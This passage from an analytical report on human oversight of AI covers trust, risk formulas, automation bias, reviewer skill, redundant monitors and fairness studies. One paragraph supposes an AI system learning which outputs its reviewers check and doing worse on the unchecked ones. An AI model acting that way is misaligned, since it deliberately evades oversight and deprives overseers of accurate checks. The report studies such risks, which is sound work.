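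The trust paper covers 50 of the 72 volunteers, because the researchers excluded sessions with technical problems and other abnormal runs. The volunteers were 19 to 39 years old. After each drive, they rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood the car, how far they agreed with its decisions, and how trustworthy it was. The average ratings were:

| | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
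| Warning | 4.96 | 4.35 |
| No warning | 3.89 | 3.89 |

Warnings affected trust more than traffic did, accounting for about 38% of the relevant variation (partial eta-squared of 0.375), compared with about 9% for traffic. Heavy traffic reduced trust only when drivers got a warning.

Trust in automated driving also fell over the session. Beforehand, 74% of the volunteers agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle, and afterwards 28% did. Answers to ten of the twelve questions in the questionnaire changed significantly, although the effect size for two of those ten was about zero. No comparison group drove the same number of times without a failure, so some of the fall could have come from the simulator.

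It is unclear how a fall in trust should change a miss probability. A driver who trusts the car less may watch it more closely and catch more failures, or may take over when the car is driving well. The paper doesn't relate trust to collisions or reaction times.

The wider project uses a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each effect depends on its causes. The network could eventually estimate the chance of a collision from a driver's experience, trust and workload. Correa-Jullian describes the team model in the dissertation as experimentally validated, and the UC Davis summary also reports success. But the 2026 trust paper lists building and validating the complete network as future work, so an analyst can't yet use the network to compare a strong driver with a weak one.

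### A general loss formula without a team

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a formula for any AI system that takes consequential actions:

**expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]**

This is the basic loss identity from the opening section with a different middle term. P(F) is the probability of failure, P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average severity of that harm. Srivastava and Sah prove that P(H | F, A) equals the probability that a failed output goes into effect, provided that every such output causes harm and nothing else does. When people are the only check, this is the overseers' miss probability.

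The level of automation runs from 0 to 1 and is the highest of three ratings:

- decision: 0 if a person decides, 0.5 if a person approves the system's decision, and 1 if the system decides alone;
- override: higher if people are less able to overrule the system;
- detection: higher if failures take longer to detect.

Taking the highest rating makes sense if any one weakness is enough to let a failure through, but it hides improvements in the lower ratings. Suppose radiologists must approve every report and the ratings are 0.5 for decision, 0.2 for override and 0.3 for detection. The level of automation is 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 even if the hospital detects failures twice as fast.

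None of the ratings covers competence, motivation or teamwork. A hospital with careful radiologists gets the same decision rating as one whose radiologists approve everything. Better teams may detect failures sooner, so an analyst could reflect some of their skill in the detection rating. But Srivastava and Sah treat override and detection mainly as design matters, such as how quickly a kill switch works. They also do not specify the equation relating the level of automation to the probability of harm.

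### Why the Knight Capital figure fails

Srivastava and Sah illustrate the formula with Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. New software had reactivated old code, and the system kept trading until people stopped it. They set the level of automation at 0.9, assume that the firm could have lost at most $500 million, and calculate:

**$440 million ≈ P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million**

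This gives a failure probability of about 0.98 for each software deployment, which they call near-certain failure.

The calculation treats a single loss as the average loss per deployment. To estimate the failure probability, an analyst would need to know how many times the firm had deployed software. If one of 200 deployments had failed, the estimate would be 0.5%.

The failure probability also depends on the exposure that Srivastava and Sah assumed. An exposure of $1 billion would give a probability of 0.49, while $450 million would give 1.09, which is impossible. The formula requires the average severity when harm occurs, not the largest possible loss.

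Another problem is that Srivastava and Sah use 0.9, a rating of automation, as the probability of harm. In their later example about a bank, an automation level of 0.9 goes with a harm probability of 0.85. Using 0.85 in the Knight Capital calculation gives a failure probability of 1.04.

They use the 0.98 to compare two remedies. Better oversight, including a kill switch that acts within five minutes, would reduce the probability of harm to an assumed 0.15 and the expected loss to about $74 million. Better testing would reduce the failure probability to 0.1 and the expected loss to $45 million. They conclude that the firm should have shifted its budget towards controls on deployment. But by their own figures, testing is the better choice unless it costs much more, and they don't give its cost.

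A five-minute kill switch would also have worked mainly by limiting the severity. If the firm lost money at a steady rate, it would have lost about $49 million in the first five minutes, so the switch would have greatly reduced the harm but not prevented it. The formula is still a sound way to separate failures from the controls on them, but we can't take its values from this example.

### Where the team's miss probability would go

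Srivastava and Sah's bank example is more useful for showing how the formula could include a team. The bank uses AI to assess 1,000 loan applications a month. The AI fails on 3% of them, and each failure that causes harm costs $50,000. With almost full automation, 85% of failures cause harm, at an expected cost of $1,275,000 a month. With human review of loans above $10,000, only 15% cause harm, and the expected cost falls to $225,000.

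In a 2026 risk model, Srivastava and Sah assume a human miss rate of 15%. They call their loan example stylised and don't say who the reviewers are or how the reviewers achieve this rate. The rate also has to include failures on smaller loans, which nobody reviews.

An analyst could separate the two by adding the team, T, to the middle term:

**P(H | F, A, T) = u + (1 − u) × m**

Here u is the share of failures that nobody reviews, and m is the probability that the team misses a failure it reviews. The design of the system largely determines u, while m depends on both the design and the people.

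Suppose 10% of the failures involve loans too small for review. Reviewers would then have to miss only about 6% of the failures they see to reach the assumed 15% overall. The two teams from the opening section, with miss probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, would do worse:

| Arrangement | Share of failures that go through | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|
| Almost full automation | 85% | $1,275,000 |
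| Review by the weaker team | 46% | $690,000 |
| Review by the stronger team | 19% | $285,000 |

Srivastava and Sah assume that review costs $100,000 a month, so in this example it would be worthwhile with either team. Team quality matters when deciding whether to replace or train the weaker team. Doing so would be worth up to $405,000 a month, a benefit that a model with no term for the team would omit.

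Srivastava and Sah assume that P(F) doesn't depend on the level of automation, but recognise that heavy automation at Knight Capital may have discouraged testing. Frequent failures and weak oversight could then occur together, as in the hospital example at the end of the previous section.

The proposed test of the formula would need more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 from systems with little automation. Experts would rate the automation in each case. The researchers would also need to know how many systems had no incident, because they can't work out how common incidents are from a list of incidents alone.

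This plan would separate good teams from bad ones only if somebody also recorded who oversaw each system. Srivastava and Sah do recommend logging near misses, which are failures caught before they take effect. An analyst could estimate each team's miss probability directly from its counts of caught and missed failures. The estimate would be too low if many missed failures never came to light.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for general-purpose AI

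Chatbots and other general-purpose AI systems are harder to assess because they can fail in ways nobody has seen before. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a framework and a workbook for assessing them. Assessors start from aspects of the system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge and the means it has to act. They then trace pathways from these aspects to harm in society, accounting for how the system interacts with people and institutions.

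Human and organisational causes fit into this framework as links in a pathway. For example, if an AI system could give somebody access to private data, one link might be that the security team doesn't notice or has no authority to act. Assessors are asked to document their assumptions and evidence, which lets others challenge an assumption such as "the security team will stop this".

Wisakanto and colleagues estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is too little data for exact probabilities. These bands suit rare and unfamiliar risks, but they can hide differences between teams. The two teams from the opening section let through 2 and 8 failures per 1,000 outputs. Both rates fall between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, so the teams could get the same likelihood band despite a fourfold difference in harm. An assessor can avoid this by recording the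 estimated miss probability separately before choosing a band.

The framework is also meant to address a limit of older methods. Engineers can estimate a power grid's reliability from the failure rates of its parts, but Wisakanto and colleagues argue that modern AI systems can't be separated into parts so neatly. They compare such a system to a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running, and warn that the AI system may discover and exploit new ways to fail.

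Any fixed human error probability is a problem in assessing oversight of an AI system, because the system's errors can change. Unlike a reactor's pumps, an AI system might learn which outputs its reviewers check and do worse on the others. Even if it doesn't, an update can replace obvious errors with subtle ones. The same reviewers could then be much more likely to miss errors, so an organisation would have to measure that probability again after each major update.

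## Experiments on skill, training and second reviewers

To put a team's miss probability into a risk model, an analyst needs to know how much it varies with the people on the team. Experiments can measure this directly. Researchers put known errors into an AI system's output, show it to people who differ in experience or training, or who work alone or in pairs, and count the errors they miss. These counts are much better evidence than questionnaire scores, but few come from established teams doing their ordinary work.

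### Telling skill from readiness to intervene

Two overseers can be equally good at telling wrong outputs from right ones and still miss very different numbers of failures. One intervenes on a slight suspicion, while the other waits until almost certain. Signal detection theory, which lies behind Gaube and colleagues' description of monitoring, measures skill and readiness separately:

- sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d prime") is how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from right ones;
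- the criterion (c) is how much evidence the overseer wants before intervening, so a higher c means more reluctance.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to overseers who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

Both measures come from two rates. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs on which the overseer intervenes, so it equals 1 minus the miss probability. The false alarm rate is the share of right outputs on which the overseer intervenes. In the formulas, z turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84:

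**d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)**

**c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate))**

Here are two overseers who each check 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong:

| | Eager overseer | Reluctant overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 50% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 5% |
| d′ | 1.68 | 1.64 |
| c | 0 | 0.82 |
| Failures missed | 4 | 10 |
| Right outputs stopped | 196 | 49 |

The reluctant overseer is almost as skilled but misses two and a half times as many failures. The eager one catches 6 more failures but also stops 147 more good outputs, or about 25 for each extra failure caught. In head scans, finding one more bleed may be worth 25 unnecessary second looks, but a bank checking small loans might not accept that ratio.

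If the reluctant overseer's criterion fell to 0 and their skill stayed the same, their hit rate would rise to 79% and their false alarm rate to 21%. This change would require no training in how to spot errors. Their employer might bring it about by not blaming people who stop the system and turn out to be wrong.

An experiment that counts only missed errors can make greater suspicion look like greater skill. A course that just tells people to be suspicious will reduce misses, but it will also increase false alarms. To show that the course improved skill, researchers also have to report how participants judged correct outputs.

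### Experience and wrong AI advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists with three levels of experience. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating presented as an AI system's. The first 10 of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

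| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

The d′ values are estimated from the two averages in each row. A wrong rating when the suggestion was right counts as a false alarm, because the radiologist must have departed from the suggestion. A correct rating when the suggestion was wrong counts as a hit. The estimates are somewhat low, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion but picked another wrong category counts as having missed the error.

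All three groups disagreed with correct suggestions about equally often, in 18–20% of cases. The very experienced radiologists were therefore better at knowing when to disagree with the machine, not just more willing to. The inexperienced ones disagreed with wrong and correct suggestions at almost the same rate, so their disagreement was of no use as a check.

But even the very experienced group missed 55% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 80% for the inexperienced group. The inexperienced group's miss rate was about one and a half times as high, whereas the training and experience factor in SPAR-H can change an error probability 20-fold. The ratio is small partly because a miss probability of 80% can't rise much further. Odds have no upper limit, but the inexperienced group's odds of a miss were still only about 3.4 times as high. The comparison is rough, because SPAR-H's factor describes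 reactor crews, but it is a reason not to assume that experience will make automation bias negligible.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying Dratsch and colleagues' figures directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated. The 30% error rate in the main set is also high, and radiologists who saw that many errors at work would probably stop trusting the tool. Automation bias could be stronger with a tool that is nearly always right than it was in the experiment.

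The figures also compare right advice with wrong advice, so we can't tell from them how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 images unaided. Some would have made the same mistakes anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainees in breast imaging, has the same problem because it counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. The reason for a miss doesn't matter to an analyst who only wants the miss probability, but a manager needs to know it to choose between a better tool and better-trained staff.

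*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that includes the unaided comparison. Nine readers examined 20 scans of brain arteries with and without AI marks, some of which falsely indicated an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. On the scans with false marks, inexperienced readers chose the rating "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. For very experienced readers, it was 19 both times. With so few readers, one unusually stubborn or trusting person could account for much of the difference between groups.

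Experience may help most with false marks of this kind, because the mark shows an expert where to look. Dratsch and colleagues similarly found that inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow overly alarming suggestions. Their bias score averaged 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

A lesion that the AI overlooks gives the expert no such cue, and skill in judging suspicious areas can't help a radiologist who never looks at the lesion. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an experiment in which the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave no warning. Eye tracking showed that readers looked less often and more briefly at these cases.

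### Whether the overseer is better than the AI system

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the most comprehensive evidence on people working with AI, combining the results of 106 experiments. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers reported the differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' g.

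On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The typical combination therefore did not achieve what Gaube and colleagues call synergy. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a radiologist does with the head-scan tool.

Combining people with AI produced better results than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

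Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the bird task, people reduced the AI's errors from 27 per 100 to 10. In the hotel task, people increased the errors from 27 to 31, because they overturned more right answers than wrong ones. A miss probability alone can't represent the second result, because overseers who miss every failure leave the errors at 27, and only false alarms can raise the number.

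Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who outperform the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. In signal detection terms, they have a higher d′. For example, someone who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones has little basis for correcting an AI that can.

Surprisingly, the type of participant, such as doctors, students or people hired online for small tasks, made no significant difference to the results across the 106 experiments. This is compatible with the mammography experiment, in which everybody rated the same images, because in the 106 experiments doctors did medical tasks and other people did other tasks. Being a doctor also doesn't guarantee being better than the AI at a particular task. An organisation that wants to know whether its overseers will help could test them without the AI and compare their accuracy with the AI's.

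The average may not apply to a particular workplace, because the results varied enormously between experiments and about 85% of them concerned choices among a fixed set of options. All the experiments came out between January 2020 and June 2023, so they don't include more recent AI systems. As AI improves, overseers will be worse than the system at more tasks, and if the pattern holds, their interventions will more often reduce accuracy.

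Average accuracy, like an average miss probability, counts trivial and grave errors equally. Overseers who wrongly overturn ten harmless decisions and prevent one death are less accurate than the AI, but most people would still want them to oversee it. Vaccaro and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kinds of performance the experiments measured.

### What training changes

Sterz and colleagues note that the benefits of training overseers appear inconsistent across studies. One difficulty is that many courses teach several things at once, such as how a system works, when it fails and how to resist the temptation to accept its answers.

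A randomised trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. They had all spent 20 hours learning about language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave half the physicians unaltered recommendations and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

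Physicians offered unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points. Using the chatbot was optional, and about 70% of the participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

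The trial is good evidence that 20 hours of training don't make physicians immune to bad advice. It doesn't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Physicians without the course might have lost the same 14 points, or they might have lost 30. The participants also worked on written cases with a time limit, and had no patient to examine or colleague to ask.

An older experiment, reported by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in *Automation bias and errors*, did vary the training by giving participants different instructions before they worked with automated aids. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission, in which people follow an aid's wrong instruction despite contradictory information, but not errors of omission, in which people fail to respond to an event because the aid didn't report it.

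This fits the pattern in the imaging experiments. People can be trained to compare every recommendation with other evidence, and seeing a recommendation reminds them to do so. When the machine reports nothing, they get no reminder. A course on automation bias could therefore help radiologists reject the head-scan tool's false marks without helping them find the bleeds it misses, even though missed bleeds are usually the more dangerous errors. The AI Act's clause on awareness of automation bias may have the same limit.

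An analyst should therefore not use a single reduced miss probability for trained overseers across all kinds of failure. Skitka and colleagues' evidence suggests that the reduction applies to wrong recommendations but not to missing warnings. The physician trial suggests caution even for wrong recommendations, because all its planted errors were of that kind.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) kept the training the same and changed the information that physicians saw. The 72 physicians, who had AI training, again diagnosed six cases, this time with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained serious errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with a rating for each piece of advice and a traffic light in a matching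 colour. The rating was the average of judgements by three language models from different families.

The physicians with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be anything from slight to large. The earlier trial, which found a loss of 14 points, used different physicians and a different chatbot, so the two results don't show that the warnings recovered about half of that loss.

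It's also unclear whether the physicians became better overseers. The traffic light may have prompted them to think harder about doubtful advice, or they may have simply obeyed it. Either would raise their scores as long as the light was usually right. Telling the two apart would require cases in which the three rating models made the same mistake as ChatGPT and the light was wrongly green. If physicians accepted the bad advice in those cases, the warnings would have shifted their automation bias from ChatGPT to the traffic light.

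### Why two monitors may be no better than one

Organisations often add a second overseer to make up for the limits of one, as the AI Act requires for biometric identification. Experiments with pairs suggest that the second overseer can help much less than multiplying the two miss probabilities would predict.

Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss an event that the automation didn't report, and as likely to follow a wrong automated instruction. The formulas for human reliability analysis would give this result if the second person's errors were completely dependent on the first's.

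This result doesn't show that crew members always make the same mistakes. Two people may divide the work so that only one of them watches a particular instrument, so the event gets only one check. They may also talk each other out of a correct suspicion. An experiment can also fail to detect a modest benefit, so "equally likely" doesn't prove that the second person added nothing.

Another explanation is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when other people share a task. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey studied it by giving 36 participants three simultaneous tasks modelled on control-room work in a chemical plant. One task was to check a highly reliable automated process. Some participants were solely responsible for this check, and others were in a group where more than one person was assigned to it.

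*Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* gives results for three groups. Participants in the first monitored alone. The experimenters told the second group that a crewmate would monitor the same process in parallel. They told the third group the same, and added that they would track each person's performance and report it back afterwards.

People who merely knew about a crewmate checked the automation significantly less than people in the other two groups and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. The prospect of individual feedback reduced the effect. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments on the same question.

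Loafing is a different problem from dependence. It makes each person more likely to miss a failure, even if the two people's misses are unrelated. Suppose one person working alone misses 10% of failures, and that each of two people who rely on the other misses 30%:

| | Each person misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, with moderate dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort | 10% | 1% | 2.3% |
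| Reduced effort | 30% | 9% | 12% |

If two reviewers make less effort and each misses 30% of failures, but their misses are independent, together they miss 9%, hardly better than the 10% that one person misses at full effort. If their misses are moderately dependent instead, the pair misses about 12%, which is worse than one careful person. An analyst who measured the miss probability of a reviewer working alone and squared it would estimate 1% for the pair, too low by a factor of 12. The 30% is only an illustration, but the example shows why analysts should test reviewers in pairs.

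The effect of individual feedback is another reason for two readers to record their findings separately, because a hospital could then tell each reader which errors they missed. Individual records might also make people defensive, particularly if managers use them to punish mistakes, and the laboratory experiments were not designed to measure such effects over months.

These experiments also don't show how people behave when they know and depend on each other. The Berlin participants had only an experimenter's word that somebody else was monitoring. A radiologist may read a scan less carefully because a trusted colleague will also read it, or more carefully because that colleague will notice a sloppy report. A team that has practised together might agree that one person looks at the area the AI has marked while the other reads the rest of the image first.

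In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), breast radiologists read screening mammograms in pairs and discussed cases to reach a consensus, which is closer to ordinary teamwork. They did this first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. This design can show how AI affects a pair, but measuring what the second radiologist adds would also require comparing the pair's decisions with those of each radiologist alone.

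### Estimating misses when failures are rare

Half of the mammograms that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues selected showed cancer, and one of their aims was to find out how such a high share affects radiologists. A high share of errors can also affect the results of experiments on oversight. The physician trials put errors into half the cases, because participants would otherwise have to work through hundreds of cases to see enough errors for a hit rate to be measured. People who expect many errors are usually readier to intervene, so their hit rate may be higher in an experiment than at work.

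Signal detection theory offers a partial correction. Suppose a radiologist has a d′ of 1.68 and a criterion of 0 in a test, so the miss probability is 20%. At work, where the AI is wrong on only 2% of scans, the same radiologist's criterion might rise to 0.82. The miss probability would then be about 49%, although the radiologist's skill hasn't changed.

An analyst can't directly observe the criterion the radiologist uses at work, but can count how often the radiologist overrides the tool. With a d′ of 1.68 and an AI that fails on 2% of scans, a radiologist with a criterion of 0 would override about 21% of outputs, and one with a criterion of 0.82 would override about 6%. The analyst can therefore estimate the miss probability from the override rate and the test result, even if the hospital never learns about most of the misses.

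The estimate holds only if the radiologist is as skilled at work as in the test, which is doubtful on a night shift or after an update that makes the tool's errors harder to see. If d′ at work is only 1, an override rate of 6% means that the radiologist misses about 73% of the failures, not 49%.

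## Studies of ethics and of collaboration across departments

The experiments on skill used tasks with a right answer, such as whether a mammogram looked suspicious. Unfairness is harder to check. An overseer may fully understand an output and see nothing wrong with it, or may see that it is unfair and let it through anyway. One large experiment tested whether professionals correct discriminatory advice. Most of the research on collaboration between departments consists of interviews.

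### Two meanings of ethics

An "ethical" overseer may be someone who notices when an output is morally wrong. For example, a personnel manager might see that a hiring tool marks people down for gaps in their work history, and realise that this mostly hurts mothers. "Ethical" may also mean being willing to act on such a discovery against the employer's interest, for instance by delaying a recruitment round that the head of sales wants finished.

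Moral recognition affects the chance of noticing a failure, and willingness to act affects the chance of effective action. If one manager recognises 90% of unfair rankings and challenges 40% of those, and another recognises 40% and challenges 90% of those, both let 64% of the unfair rankings through.

Fear of the consequences can keep people from challenging an output. Guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, asks that people who oversee automated decisions have the authority to act independently without fear of repercussions, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary, *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025).

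### Fair and discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran the experiment on discriminatory advice, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, a task that stood in for performance at work. Each also received a loan worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back.

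The researchers then trained AI models to predict which applicants would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals from the two countries each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Of these, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose did more sums or repaid more of the loan.

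The researchers made moral recognition about as easy as it could be. They told people with the generic model that it took gender and nationality into account, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a separate grade for each characteristic, so a professional could see a woman lose marks for being a woman.

But the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the discriminatory advice, and they followed neither closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

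The discriminatory advice still affected who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair model, the bias against men disappeared but the nationality bias did not shrink. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians. Even a weak influence can matter over many decisions. If advice moves choices between equally good men and women from an even split to 55–45, men will be chosen 100 more times than women in 1,000 such choices.

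In signal detection terms, people who reject discriminatory advice no more often than fair advice have a sensitivity to discrimination of about zero. But each professional saw only one model, and people who saw both might have told them apart.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the longer report on the experiment, found no difference in how fair the professionals rated the fair and the generic models. Some professionals may have skimmed the instructions. Others may have known that the model used gender and thought this acceptable, since only 17% had called gender irrelevant when describing their own preferences beforehand. More transparency would help only people who missed the information.

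The professionals' preferences also affected their choices. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians preferred Italians. These preferences had about the same influence with no AI, fair AI and generic AI, which eased the worry that prejudiced people would use a fair grade as a baseline to discriminate more precisely. But Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair model partly to favour the kinds of applicants they liked. Overseers of a hiring tool can therefore make unfair decisions of their own as well as miss the tool's.

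Ignoring the advice also cost the professionals money:

| Task and model | Average result of the applicants they chose | Average result of the applicants the model recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Lending, generic | 109.8 repaid | 119.8 repaid |
| Lending, fair | 107.2 repaid | 114.9 repaid |
| Hiring, generic | 59.9 sums | 64.8 sums |
| Hiring, fair | 59.9 sums | 61.2 sums |

The models' advantage may be overstated, because the researchers did not test them on a separate group of applicants. But professionals without AI did no better than chance, so they had little skill at this task. Recruiters who read real CVs and meet candidates have more information, and might override a model for better reasons.

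The experiment provides little evidence about willingness to act against an employer, because the professionals had no manager to displease. Follow-up interviews and small group sessions with 13 volunteers addressed this more directly. The volunteers distinguished between their own biases, their organisation's and society's. They saw their role as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company's interests first.

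Thirteen volunteers are too few to estimate how common this attitude is, and people may not act the way they talk. If the attitude is widespread, an overseer will usually be about as fair as the employer wants. That could help fairness at a company that clearly values fairness more than speed. Of the professionals in the experiment, 71% said their company had a diversity policy, but such a policy may not cover what a recruiter should do when it conflicts with a hiring target.

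The volunteers wanted clearer guidance on when to override AI advice, and feedback on whether their decisions turned out well. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) proposes both, along with giving decision-makers data on their own possible biases, but the experiment did not test any of these remedies.

### Whether a code of ethics changes decisions

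Professional bodies try to influence their members through written codes of ethics. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large organisation for computing professionals. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories about dilemmas at work involving issues such as collecting user data, copying code and reporting problems.

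Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the backbone was the ACM code, and showed them a short version of it. For each story, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers to any of the stories. One story resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a diesel car's pollution only when it detected an official test. Going by the published counts, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code would have written such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it.

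The study had so few participants that it could have missed a useful effect of the code. In the story about responsibility to report, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first of the two answers, compared with 59% of those who did not. A rough 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from −6 to +31 percentage points.

The control group had also just read that the company had strong ethical standards. The experiment therefore tested whether the code adds anything to a general appeal to ethics, not whether such appeals work. It also measured only what people said they would do, and they faced no angry manager or missed deadline. Several earlier experiments in other fields found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, while others found no effect.

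News stories may work better. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal said they would write the cheating software, while the other students were significantly more likely to say they would. McNamara and colleagues suggest showing developers how their decisions resemble notorious cases. But students who follow such news may already care more about ethics. Researchers would have to assign the stories at random to find out whether they help.

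At Volkswagen, some engineers objected to management about the software but did not go to the authorities. They had already recognised the problem, so a code telling them that cheating is wrong would have added little. They needed a way to get the decision changed without ruining their careers. A code can help a little, because it gives employees a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on personal opinion.

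### What goes wrong at handovers

An overseer's ethics may make no difference if the person who can fix the problem works in another department. In *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021), Nahar, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 45 people at 28 organisations about how data scientists and software engineers work together on products that use machine learning. They sought participants from a variety of jobs, countries and types of company, and found them through personal contacts, professional events, LinkedIn and recommendations.

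The interviews pointed to three difficult places where work passes between teams:

- requirements, when teams have to turn what the product should do into what the model should do;
- training data, when they negotiate how much data the model needs and how good it must be;
- integration, when engineers build the finished model into the product.

Poor communication between teams can leave gaps in oversight. If nobody tells the data scientists which errors would be dangerous, they may improve a model's average accuracy while the worst errors remain. If the engineers don't know which data the model learned from, they can't warn overseers where it is likely to fail. *Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026), a study of the semiconductor industry, notes that ordinary software documentation often fails to capture how a model behaves and which data it depends on.

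One of the organisations was building a health product for a government client. Its eight-person team had only one data scientist, who felt somewhat isolated. The team had a distant relationship with the client and got feedback only when something went wrong. A team in that position learns only about the failures its client notices.

Nahar and colleagues interviewed few managers and no clients, and at several organisations they spoke to only one person. An engineer's account of a careless data science team may therefore be one-sided. Ten interviewees commented on a draft of the paper and broadly agreed with it, which somewhat reduces the risk of misunderstandings but not the risk of a biased sample.

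### Fairness work that nobody assigned

Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry*, looked more directly at ethical problems. Through interviews and design workshops, they spoke to 23 people who had already worked on AI fairness. The participants came from 17 companies, nine of which had at least 25,000 employees, and were recruited through contacts at large technology companies, social media and referrals from other participants.

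Technical staff tended to judge a model by its outputs, while designers and product managers thought more about how it might harm users. Some participants tried to combine the two approaches. One product manager used regular team meetings to have the whole team evaluate what the model's false positives and false negatives would mean for users. A data scientist worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained fairness measures through real situations in healthcare.

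This bridging could improve moral recognition, because an engineer may not see an error rate as unfair until somebody explains whom it harms. It was often voluntary and unrewarded. One engineer wrote teaching materials in her spare time, and her company adopted them for new employees.

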